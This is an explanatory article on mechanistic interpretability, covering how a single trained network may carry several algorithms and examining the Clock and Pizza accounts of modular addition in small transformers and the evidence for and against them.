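# Mixtures of algorithms inside a single trained neural network

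## What it means for one network to run several algorithms

A neural network contains a mixture of algorithms when one set of trained weights carries out more than one procedure for the same task. The topic belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Papers in the field often look for the algorithm behind a behaviour, which assumes, perhaps wrongly, that there is only one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway without showing whether that pathway is enough by itself or is one of several that produce the behaviour together. Modular addition (addition that wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do at twelve) became the first test case, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained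 on it sometimes run several copies of an algorithm in parallel. There are now similar claims about language models.

### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a chain of layers that each do simple arithmetic. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (often setting negative values to zero), and passes the results to the next layer, which has its own weights. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on many examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones (the loss), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers choose the training procedure and the examples, but they don't choose the algorithm that the finished weights carry out, and usually don't know what it is.

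Most of the networks that matter here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives its input as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in toy tasks, single numbers, and it represents each token by a vector, the token's embedding. Two kinds of layer then alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions: it consists of several heads, and each head computes how strongly one position should draw on the others and brings over a blend in those proportions. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms the vector it finds there. Neither kind of layer replaces that vector. Each adds its own output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Written out as Barez and colleagues do, and leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at the end is

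final vector = embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + …

with one term for everything that any layer has written. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns this vector into one raw score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that only the differences between logits count: a lead of one logit over a rival means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

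### One function, many algorithms

The function a network computes is the pairing of inputs with outputs, and an algorithm is a way of getting from the inputs to the outputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this distinction by defining a task as a function and an algorithm as a graph whose inner nodes stand for intermediate quantities, each computed from the nodes before it. For example, adding three numbers x, y and z is one function with at least two algorithms, one that computes x + y first and one that computes y + z first.

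Even very small functions can be computed by many algorithms. Exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One can compute it as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted 56 formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and negation and go no more than three operations deep.

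If two algorithms both give the right answer on every input, an observer cannot tell from the answers alone which one a network uses. The network's confidence might distinguish them, because one algorithm may produce a wide lead for the top answer in the logits on inputs where the other produces a narrow one. Errors might also distinguish them, because a trained network carries out any algorithm only approximately, and a procedure that works perfectly on the training range can fail outside it. For example, a pupil who adds in columns and forgets a carry is off by exactly ten or a hundred, while one who estimates is off by a small, irregular amount. Otherwise, the observer has to look inside the network for the intermediate quantities each algorithm would compute.

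Researchers looking for an algorithm inside a network usually look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. One tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to read some quantity, such as x + y, from the network's internal vectors. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in the output. Causal evidence requires an intervention such as ablation, in which the researcher removes a component, or replaces its output with a neutral value, and sees what changes.

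An interchange intervention is a more targeted test. Geiger and colleagues explain it using the three-number sum. To test whether certain neurons hold x + y, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the values of those neurons. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3), which should give 6, but overwrites the neurons with the recorded values. If the neurons hold x + y, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Neurons that held y + z would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6), so these inputs can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Recording from (4, 5, 9) instead can, because the output is then 12 if the neurons hold x + y and 15 if they hold y + z. A candidate algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which it predicts the network's output correctly.

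Showing that two algorithms each fit a network does not establish that the network runs both. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then checked two candidate algorithms against every subset of its neurons. Both candidates passed with perfect scores, in 159 different placements altogether. They concluded that the test is too permissive to single out an explanation. This seems a safer reading than that the network runs both algorithms, since it has only six hidden neurons to divide between them.

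### Four forms of mixture

The phrase "several algorithms" may not have a definite meaning, because any mixture can also be described as one larger algorithm that runs A, runs B and adds the results. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a model's algorithm as a global strategy realised across the full network, and by that definition every network has exactly one. There is also no agreed way to count algorithms, because the field has no precise notion of what makes an interpretation valid, as Sun and Toneva point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

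Running several algorithms is different from running several steps of one algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the ordinary picture, in which different parts of a network learn different steps of an algorithm, so removing one step makes the procedure fail. A candidate algorithm is an explicit procedure, with named intermediate quantities, that would solve the task on its own, at least on the inputs it handles. The difference is testable because if a network contains two such algorithms, removing one should leave the other working, perhaps with less confidence or on fewer inputs.

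In an *additive mixture*, several algorithms run on the same input and their contributions add up in the output. A teacher does this when she marks an essay by adding a checklist score to a score for overall impression. In *switching by input*, different inputs go to different algorithms, as when someone knows 6 × 7 by heart but does 46 × 7 on paper. *Parallel copies* run the same algorithm with different settings, as when a surveyor triangulates the height of a hill from three spots and combines the readings. In *change over training*, the mix of algorithms changes as the network learns. A child who adds on her fingers comes to remember the sums, and for some months does both.

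These forms can overlap. Parallel copies must combine their outputs, usually by addition, and when one algorithm replaces another during training, the two may add their outputs while both are present. Additive mixture and switching are the easiest to confuse, because both can look like a blend when a researcher averages over many inputs. They differ on a single input, where a network that switches cleanly uses only one algorithm, so removing the other should not change the output.

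### Two networks in the space of one

That a network *can* hold two complete algorithms is easy to prove. Let network A have one hidden layer of m neurons and compute V·σ(Wx). Here x is the input, W holds the weights from the input to the neurons, σ is the non-linear bend at each neuron, and V is the readout, the weights from the neurons to the outputs. Let network B, also with m neurons, compute V′·σ(W′x). Now build a layer of 2m neurons. Stack W on top of W′, so that the first m neurons receive the input through A's weights and the remaining m through B's, and set the readouts V and V′ next to each other. The output of the wide network is

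V·σ(Wx) + V′·σ(W′x),

which is exactly A's output plus B's. No connection runs between the halves.

The construction is nearly the same with more layers. Each middle weight matrix has A's weights in one diagonal block, B's in another, and zeros everywhere else. Petersen and Zech prove the general result, for any number of networks and any weighted sum of their outputs, in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). If one network is shallower than another, it can be extended with layers that copy its output forward, though these need some extra width. Transformers allow something similar. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe that an attention head works on a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so heads can write to completely separate subspaces and not interact.

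The construction proves that suitable weights exist. It gives no reason to think that training ever finds them, or keeps them if it does. Someone put those zeros in by hand, whereas training starts from random weights with connections running everywhere, and an ordinary loss contains no term that rewards keeping two computations apart. The argument also works for any A and B whatever, including a B that is useless, so it cannot favour one mixture over another. And B takes up m neurons that could have gone into doing A more accurately. Whether real networks contain anything of the kind is a question for experiment. (Nor need a real mixture be this tidy. Two algorithms might share neurons, or an early stage, and still be distinct further on.)

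### Averaging probabilities and averaging logits

If two algorithms contribute to one output, the result depends on where the network combines them. Suppose a question has three possible answers. Algorithm A gives a high probability to answer 1, algorithm B gives a high probability to answer 3, and both give a modest probability to answer 2, the compromise.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
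| A alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B alone | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Probabilities averaged | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.455 |
| Logits averaged | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |
| Logits added | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.345 |

Averaging the probabilities keeps both peaks and leaves the compromise, answer 2, at 0.09, the probability each algorithm gave it. Averaging the logits raises it to 0.32, almost level with the two favourites. This happens because a logit is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a probability, and the logarithm of a very small probability is strongly negative. For answer 1 the two logarithms are −0.105 and −4.605, with a mean of −2.355. For answer 2 both are −2.408. B's very low probability for answer 1 therefore pulls that answer's mean down almost to the level of answer 2, even though A gives answer 1 a high probability.

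With slightly different probabilities, averaging the logits can make the compromise the most probable answer, even though neither algorithm would have chosen it. If A gives (0.89, 0.10, 0.01) and B gives (0.01, 0.10, 0.89), the averaged logits yield roughly (0.33, 0.35, 0.33). Averaging the probabilities would have left the compromise at 0.10.

Statisticians call the two rules linear and logarithmic pooling. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, liken the linear rule to a logical OR, since an answer does well if either source gives it a high probability, and the logarithmic rule to an AND. Averaging logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling, so the logarithmic rule is closely related to what Hinton (2000), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, called a product of experts,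 in which an option that satisfies one expert but violates another's constraint is ruled out. In the extreme case, if any one source gives an answer zero probability, its combined probability is also zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which applies both rules to parts of a network, calls this the veto effect.

The AND is sometimes what one wants. Eric Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under bed 1 and seen nothing, another has looked under bed 2 and seen nothing, and each splits nearly all the probability evenly between the two beds they haven't checked. Averaging their probabilities gives bed 3 about 50%, while averaging their logits gives it 94.6%.

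A transformer naturally combines algorithms by adding their logits. If A's components write a vector a into the residual stream and B's write b, the final vector contains a + b, and the unembedding, being a matrix, turns that sum into A's logits plus B's logits. The network applies the softmax once, after this addition. To average probabilities instead, it would have to exponentiate and normalise each algorithm's scores separately before combining them. Its MLP layers might manage an approximation, but addition in the residual stream alone does not average probabilities. Elhage and colleagues show the additive form in a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs. Multiplying out its weights splits the logits exactly into a direct path, which predicts the next token from the current one alone ("Obama" after "Barack"), and one path per attention head, which adjusts the prediction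 based on an earlier token. They call the model an ensemble of these simple predictors.

A network that switches between algorithms can still match linear pooling on average. If it uses A on half of its inputs and B on the other half, its outputs average 0.455, 0.09 and 0.455, although no single output is close to those values.

The table's last row shows addition because a residual stream adds the algorithms' outputs rather than averaging them. The difference is small here because A and B disagree, but it is large when algorithms agree. For example, if two algorithms each give odds of 2 to 1 for an answer, adding their logits gives 4 to 1, instead of the 2 to 1 that averaging would give. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains that adding is right when the sources bring independent evidence and overconfident when they bring the same evidence twice. Two algorithms that read the same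 input would often bring the same evidence, though training can correct for this by shrinking their outputs.

The loss helps indicate when a mixture is worth keeping. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that, under either kind of averaging, the log-probability of the true answer is never lower than the mean of the log-probabilities the sources give it. Suppose that answer 1 is right in the example. A's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave, is 0.105 and B's is 4.605, a mean of 2.355. Averaging the logits gives a loss of 1.08, and averaging the probabilities gives 0.79. Both are lower than the mean but much higher than A's loss. So blending helps where neither algorithm is reliably right, but training should reduce B's contribution where A is always right.

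Because logits add, researchers can measure how much each component contributes to an answer, a technique that *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls direct logit attribution. The arithmetic is exact for a given input, except that a final normalisation divides everything by the overall size of the vector, so a large contribution from one component also shrinks the others. But every transformer's logits can be split this way, even if it runs a single algorithm from start to finish, and the method credits each contribution to whichever component wrote it last. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the components called readers are the source of the model's answer but write little of it themselves. When an intervention flipped the class, the answer's margin moved by −1.33. The readers directly contributed −0.36, and layers 30 to 35 contributed −1.12. The later layers are largely passing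 on what the readers found, but someone who saw only those two contributions might mistake them for two algorithms in agreement.

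## Modular addition: the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and whether they are two

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, a group at MIT used p = 59, which gives 3,481 possible input pairs, and trained small transformers on a random 80% of them. Each number enters as a separate token, and nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7, so the embeddings must acquire any such order through training.

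In the networks that the group examined first, the embeddings formed circles. There is a plane in the embedding space in which the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number, the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round in order, and with k = 17 each number sits 17/59 of a turn past the one before it. (A network usually has several such circles with different k, but one is enough to explain both algorithms.)

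### Adding angles: the Clock

The Clock algorithm adds numbers the way a clock face does. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described it in a one-layer transformer. It begins with a and b as points on the circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb), and computes the point at the sum of their angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

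It then compares this point with the point of every candidate answer c by taking a dot product, so the logit for c is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the answer c = a + b gets the highest score. On an ordinary clock, where p = 12, the numbers 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. The angles add to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock.

Every term in those two identities is the product of a factor that depends on a and a factor that depends on b. A layer that only forms weighted sums cannot compute such products, but an attention head can, because it multiplies the vector it takes from a token by a weight that also depends on the tokens.

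### Averaging points: the Pizza

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points, which puts the result somewhere inside the circle. By another pair of identities, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the difference a − b determines where on the line each midpoint falls. These lines, one per answer, cut the disc into slices, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 8 and 5, which also sum to one o'clock, is on the other side of the centre, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the direction of one o'clock.

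So the remaining job is to double an angle, and absolute values are enough for that. For a point at angle t on the unit circle, |cos t| − |sin t| is 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°. It stays within 0.17 of cos 2t everywhere, and the same trick with the axes turned by 45° gives sin 2t. A network gets absolute values cheaply from the ReLU, the nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The distance from the centre survives as a factor, and the logits come out as

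|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

That factor weakens the Pizza algorithm when the two inputs are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. On the twelve-hour clock, 10 and 4 are opposite, and so are 9 and 3. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm cannot tell them apart, even though their answers differ. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to opposite the factor shrinks to 0.027, and the right answer's lead shrinks with it.

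A trained network does the doubling with many neurons at once. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how this works in a transformer with constant attention. Each neuron responds most to one direction φ in the plane and writes to the outputs with phase 2φ. If these directions are spread evenly around the circle, the neurons' sum approximates an integral equal to ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), apart from the Pizza's factor. With the weights of their main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubled phase in a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons, which adds the embeddings first. The Pizza mechanism in networks of this kind is among the best understood in the field.

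### Two networks and two metrics

The MIT group compared two one-layer transformers. Model A has constant attention, which gives every token the same weight and so only adds vectors. Model B has ordinary trainable attention. The group devised two metrics to identify which algorithm each model used.

*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a network's output responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. For a given logit, each embedding has a gradient, the direction in which a small change would raise that logit most. The metric is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. A Pizza should score 100%, because a network that begins by adding the two embeddings responds identically to a change in either. In a Clock, the effect of changing a depends on the value of b. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. The paper treats Model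 B's score as a Clock's, but an ideal Clock would average zero over all pairs. Differentiating the Clock's formula shows that its two gradients are at an angle of w(a − b) to each other, and the cosine of that angle averages zero.

*Distance irrelevance* uses the logit of the correct answer. At c = a + b the last cosine in both formulas equals 1, so the Clock's logit is constant and the Pizza's varies only with a − b. The metric takes the standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference, averages it over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if a − b determines the logit completely and close to 1 if a − b makes no difference. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. (Section 4 of the paper opens by calling Model A the Clock and Model B the Pizza, which is a slip.)

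The group also kept one circle of Model A's embeddings at a time, deleted the rest, and fitted each formula to all 59³ logits. For each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

That 75% does not show that Model A contains some Clock. The two ideal patterns share the term cos(w(a + b − c)), and the Pizza only multiplies it by a factor that is never negative. Across all a, b and c, the correlation between the patterns is 2√2/π, or about 0.90. The Clock formula would therefore explain about 81% of the variance of a perfect Pizza, even if the network contained no Clock. A good fit to one formula cannot rule out the other, so only the difference between the two fits helps tell them apart, and in Model A that difference is large.

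### Turning the attention up

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, the MIT group trained many networks intermediate between Model A and Model B. They replaced each trained attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones and the attention rate α runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). They kept only the runs with 100% accuracy on the held-out questions.

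In "The Clock and the Pizza", networks of width 128 had Pizza scores at low attention rates and Clock scores at high ones, with a fairly sharp transition. When the width was also varied, from 32 to 512, the boundary between the two regions was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to cross it. The paper's explanation is that widening a network adds capacity to its linear layers, while each attention weight remains a single number. The paper then extended the test to width 1,024 with ordinary attention and, after several tries, obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Those scores make it a Pizza, even though its trainable attention would have allowed it to use the Clock's multiplication.

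In one network with ordinary attention, the group also tracked the logits during training. A Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded. The network may have changed from one algorithm to another, although a single run is weak evidence.

The claim that networks are Clocks or Pizzas applies, as it stands, to a minority of the networks in the sweep, because most had neither algorithm in a recognisable form. The group called a network circular if the first four principal components of its embeddings, the directions in which they vary most, matched pure cosine waves almost exactly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met this criterion, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the group left their algorithms for future study. Some of the looping curves might be ordinary circles, because principal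 component analysis can blend two circles of nearly the same size into such a curve.

The scores change continuously between the two regions, which led the group to conjecture that hybrids exist, in which some principal components act as a Clock and others as a Pizza. They documented in detail several copies of the Pizza side by side, but did not analyze a hybrid network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by a group largely at McGill University, later credited them with showing that both circuits can coexist in one network, though they had only conjectured it.

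### What a hybrid would look like

The conjecture is definite enough to calculate with, though the paper does not do so. Suppose some circles contribute Clock logits with a total strength C and one circle contributes Pizza logits with strength P. For the correct answer every cos(w(a + b − c)) equals 1, so the correct logit is

C + P · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| + noise,

where "noise" covers any variation that has nothing to do with a − b. Some such variation is real. When the MIT group isolated single circles in Model B, the correct logit varied with a + b, which neither formula predicts.

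Distance irrelevance follows at once. Among pairs with the same a − b, only the noise varies, so the average spread is the noise's standard deviation s. Over all pairs the Pizza term varies too, and the variance of |cos| round the circle is ½ − 4/π², or about 0.095. The metric is therefore

s / √(s² + 0.095 P²).

The Clock's strength C drops out of the formula because adding a constant to every logit does not change any spread. With s = 0.1, the formula gives the values below. The labels follow the paper's typical ranges, 0 to 0.4 for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock.

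| Clock strength C | Pizza strength P | Distance irrelevance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | Pizza |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | Pizza |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.54 | Clock |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.85 | Clock |

The network in the second row is five parts Clock to one part Pizza, yet the metric classifies it as a Pizza. The network in the last row contains no Clock, only a weak Pizza with relatively strong noise, and it gets the same score as Model B. So distance irrelevance measures how strong the Pizza term is relative to the noise, not the shares of Clock and Pizza, and an intermediate value is not evidence of a hybrid.

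The MIT group and Yip and colleagues both fitted the Clock and Pizza formulas one at a time. A better test would fit them together, regressing the logits at each frequency on both cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock pattern, and the same cosine multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the Pizza pattern. The coefficients would then measure the strength of each pattern without counting their shared part twice. In the hybrid that the MIT group imagined, some frequencies would have a Clock coefficient and almost no Pizza coefficient, and others the reverse. If one frequency had both, the algorithms would be mixed within a single circle, which is different from that hybrid.

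Removing the Clock circles from a hybrid should also do more damage than removing the Pizza circles. The right answer's lead is always at least what the Clock circles contribute, even on the nearly opposite pairs where the Pizza fails. If the Clock circles are sufficient by themselves, deleting the Pizza circles should lower the network's confidence but cause no errors. Deleting the Clock circles should cause errors concentrated on those nearly opposite pairs.

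### Clock logits from a Pizza mechanism

Even the joint fit can miss how a network computes its logits. The main network studied by Yip and colleagues has constant attention, so it cannot use attention to multiply. Yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, so a test based only on outputs would classify it as a Clock.

They traced the discrepancy by splitting each ReLU into two halves, since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For the part of the logits that came from the absolute values alone, the fits swapped round, with 99% for the Pizza and 85% for the Clock. The mechanism was a Pizza, as the architecture suggests, and something else was changing its logits. That turned out to be a weaker second frequency in the neurons, almost always twice the main one. Its contribution to the logits is proportional to

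−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the whole term favours the right answer where the Pizza's factor is near zero. Across 151 networks trained from different random starts, this doubled frequency was the second strongest in about 84% of neurons.

The correction can remove nearly all the variation in the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Written as a sum of cosines, this factor is 0.64 + 0.42 cos(w(a − b)) plus small remainders, so a doubled-frequency term of strength 0.42 leaves it almost constant, as in a Clock. For a network with exactly that cancellation, the Clock formula would explain 99% of the variance and the Pizza formula 82%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured.

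Now suppose the cancellation is only partial, with strength 0.2. A joint fit of the two patterns would give a Clock coefficient of 0.29 and a Pizza coefficient of 0.55, and would explain 99.8% of the variance. The network would look like a clear hybrid even though it contained no Clock. Adding the doubled-frequency pattern to the regression helps only a little, because the three patterns are nearly redundant. The logits can show which frequencies to look at, but identifying a mechanism requires looking inside the network, as Yip and colleagues did when they separated the absolute values.

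This may also explain why Model A looked so cleanly like a Pizza. The MIT group fitted its logits after deleting every circle but one, which also deleted any circle at twice that one's frequency. They found such circles in Model A, but these had little influence on its final answers. The group suspected that weight decay, which constantly pushes all weights towards zero, had pruned them. They trained with a weight decay of 2, whereas Yip and colleagues used 0.01.

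### The disc and the torus

The most direct challenge to the distinction came in December 2025, when Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that constant-attention and trainable-attention networks implement the same algorithm. They started from the first layer of neurons after the attention rather than from the logits. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and studied each group's preactivations, the values before the ReLU, as one shape.

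Their starting point is a finding of *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In that study, nearly all first-layer neurons, in transformers and in plain MLPs, had preactivations close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

a wave in a plus a wave in b, with phases φ and ψ. The group calls these simple neurons. If the Clock account were right, then in a network with trainable attention the attention layer would already have multiplied, and these neurons would depend on cos(w(a + b)) instead.

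Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that only two shapes are possible if the neurons are simple and their phases vary from neuron to neuron. If φ equals ψ in every neuron of the group, the preactivations depend on just two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and the 3,481 inputs fill a disc. Otherwise the preactivations depend on four quantities, the cosines and sines of wa and wb separately, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The proof uses little more than the addition formula for cosines and a count of dimensions.

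The theorem rules out a Clock, but only because its premise already does. The premise allows only a sum of a function of a and a function of b, which lacks the product of the two that a Clock needs. The argument therefore depends mainly on the measurements, which are of several kinds.

One analysis examined two networks that the MIT group itself had released, one labelled Pizza and one labelled Clock. In each network, the researchers ran a principal component analysis on the preactivations of the neurons of a single frequency. In both, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed the same disc. This is the most damaging result for the original account, because a term in cos(w(a + b)) would need dimensions of its own, and in that group of neurons it can account for at most 1% of the variance.

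Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four architectures: constant attention, trainable attention, an MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings, and an MLP that receives them concatenated. For each neuron they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, which lies on the diagonal a = b when the two phases agree. In both attention architectures and the MLP on sums, the pairs clustered near the diagonal. In the MLP on concatenated embeddings, the pairs spread widely and the preactivations formed a torus.

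The researchers compared the architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they coincide. It was 0.034 between the two attention architectures, and 0.17 to 0.29 between the side-by-side MLP and each of the others. They also counted the holes in the shapes found at each layer, using networks with one to three layers, 100 of each. A disc has no holes, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops and a cavity. The two attention architectures had nearly the same proportions of shapes, mostly discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later ones. The paper concludes that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

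The disc and the torus are less sharply divided than the theorem suggests, because any degree of flattening between them is possible. If a neuron's two phases differ by an angle g, a share cos²(g/2) of its variance lies in the plane of the disc and the rest lies outside it. The phases can still typically differ by about 11 degrees when the disc holds 99% of the variance. If the phases are unrelated, half the variance lies outside the plane, as in the side-by-side MLP, whose four components each carried about 25%.

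### What the older metrics show on the new networks

In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues apply the MIT group's two metrics to the new networks, this time computing gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations instead of a sample of 100. The results support their conclusion less than they suggest. They write that the distance between the two attention architectures is again small. It was 0.21 for distance irrelevance, which is modest beside the other comparisons, but 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which they rate in their own table as a "very strong difference". They also describe both attention architectures in the appendix as far from vector addition, though in the body of the paper they group them with the MLP that performs it.

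The metrics fail as labels for individual networks because the two populations overlap, but the populations still differ. If the embeddings affected a network only through their sum, the two gradients would match, as they nearly do in Model A. With trainable attention they often don't match, so the attention layer must be doing something that constant attention cannot.

In another appendix, the researchers report that with trainable attention, some first-layer neurons carry two terms at the same frequency, the simple sum of waves and a second-order term like the Clock's. They describe attention here as a nonlinearity too weak to give every neuron in the group the second-order term. This is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that the Clock never arises. It fits better with a network that is mostly Pizza in its first layer, with a small Clock-like component.

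The MLP with side-by-side inputs has no attention, yet it scores like the Clock on both metrics, with low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the metrics only detect whether the neurons' two phases differ. But they also propose that this network approximates a map from the torus to the circle, and their formula for that map is the Clock's pair of identities, including the products. A ReLU layer with enough neurons can approximate multiplication, so a network may well carry out the Clock's arithmetic in its MLP, even if none does so in its attention layer, where the MIT group had placed it.

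### One algorithm or two

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The MIT group proved that any symmetric weighted sum of the waves in a and b contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), so they defined the Pizza by its output pattern instead of by the circuit that produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues define an algorithm by the shape of its internal representations. The same network can be classified in opposite ways under the two criteria. For example, the main network of Yip and colleagues is a Clock by its logits and a Pizza by its mechanism.

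*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses a third standard, which treats all these networks as cases of one abstract procedure, an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The paper compares them to versions of a search algorithm that store their data in a list or in a queue, and it allows that "very different pizza or clock circuits" may compute the same features. By that standard, the networks share an algorithm even if the MIT group was right about every circuit.

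The disagreement is only partly about words. Whether attention forms products of a and b before the first layer of neurons is a fact about the weights, and the newer evidence on this is better. It covers far more networks, comes from the layer in question, and includes a released network that the MIT group had labelled a Clock. The original evidence for a Clock in Model B came from gradients and logits, and Yip and colleagues have shown how a Pizza can produce Clock-like logits. However, the 703 networks of each kind were trained with different settings from those in the MIT sweep, including far lighter penalties on large weights, so they are not a repeat of it.

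The Pizza algorithm therefore still describes what many of these networks do. The Clock algorithm is a valid procedure and describes some networks' outputs well, but it is now doubtful as an account of what the attention layer does. The two scores did change sharply in the attention-rate sweep, but this probably reflects a gradual change in how far the network departs from plain vector addition, rather than a switch between two separate circuits. ICLR 2026 accepted *On The Geometry and Topology of Representations*, and the MIT group does not appear to have published a reply.

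This leaves no confirmed example of a hybrid of Clock circles and Pizza circles. The most likely place to find one is within a single frequency, in the neurons that carry both kinds of term. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports both motifs in both architectures, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and the logits. If the later layers compute their terms from the first layer's disc, the two motifs are successive steps of one algorithm, and removing either should break the network. If the second-order terms from attention affect the output through a separate path, the network is an additive mixture and should still get most sums right without them. Deleting only those terms from a network with trainable attention would distinguish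 these cases, but neither group reports having tried it.

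## Modular addition: the same method at several frequencies

A trained network usually does modular addition on several circles at once, each with its own frequency k, and adds the logits they produce. This is the clearest candidate for parallel copies, because the circles follow the same formula and differ only in k.

### Why one circle is not enough

In theory, one circle is enough, because the Clock formula gives the right answer the highest logit on every input, and so does the Pizza formula when p is an odd prime. But the lead is small. With p = 59 and one Clock circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour on the circle scores cos(2π/59), or about 0.9943. Slight imperfections in the weights can overturn a lead of 0.0057.

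A second circle helps because different numbers are neighbours on it. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 is 119, which is two full turns of 59 plus 1. At frequency 3 the neighbours differ by 20, and at frequency 44 they differ by 4. An answer that is 7 too high is therefore only one place from the right answer at frequency 17, but 21 places away at frequency 3 and 13 places away at frequency 44. Adding the three Clock scores gives 3 for the right answer and 1.94 for the best wrong answer (20 too high or too low), a lead of 1.06, which is nearly 190 times the lead from one circle.

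These three frequencies are the main ones in Model A, the Pizza network that the MIT group examined. A Pizza network also benefits from using several frequencies because the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| weakens its output at any frequency where the two inputs are nearly opposite. For example, when a − b = 26, the inputs are almost exactly opposite at frequency 17, since 17 × 26 is seven full turns of 59 plus 29, which is almost half a turn. They are not nearly opposite at the other two frequencies.

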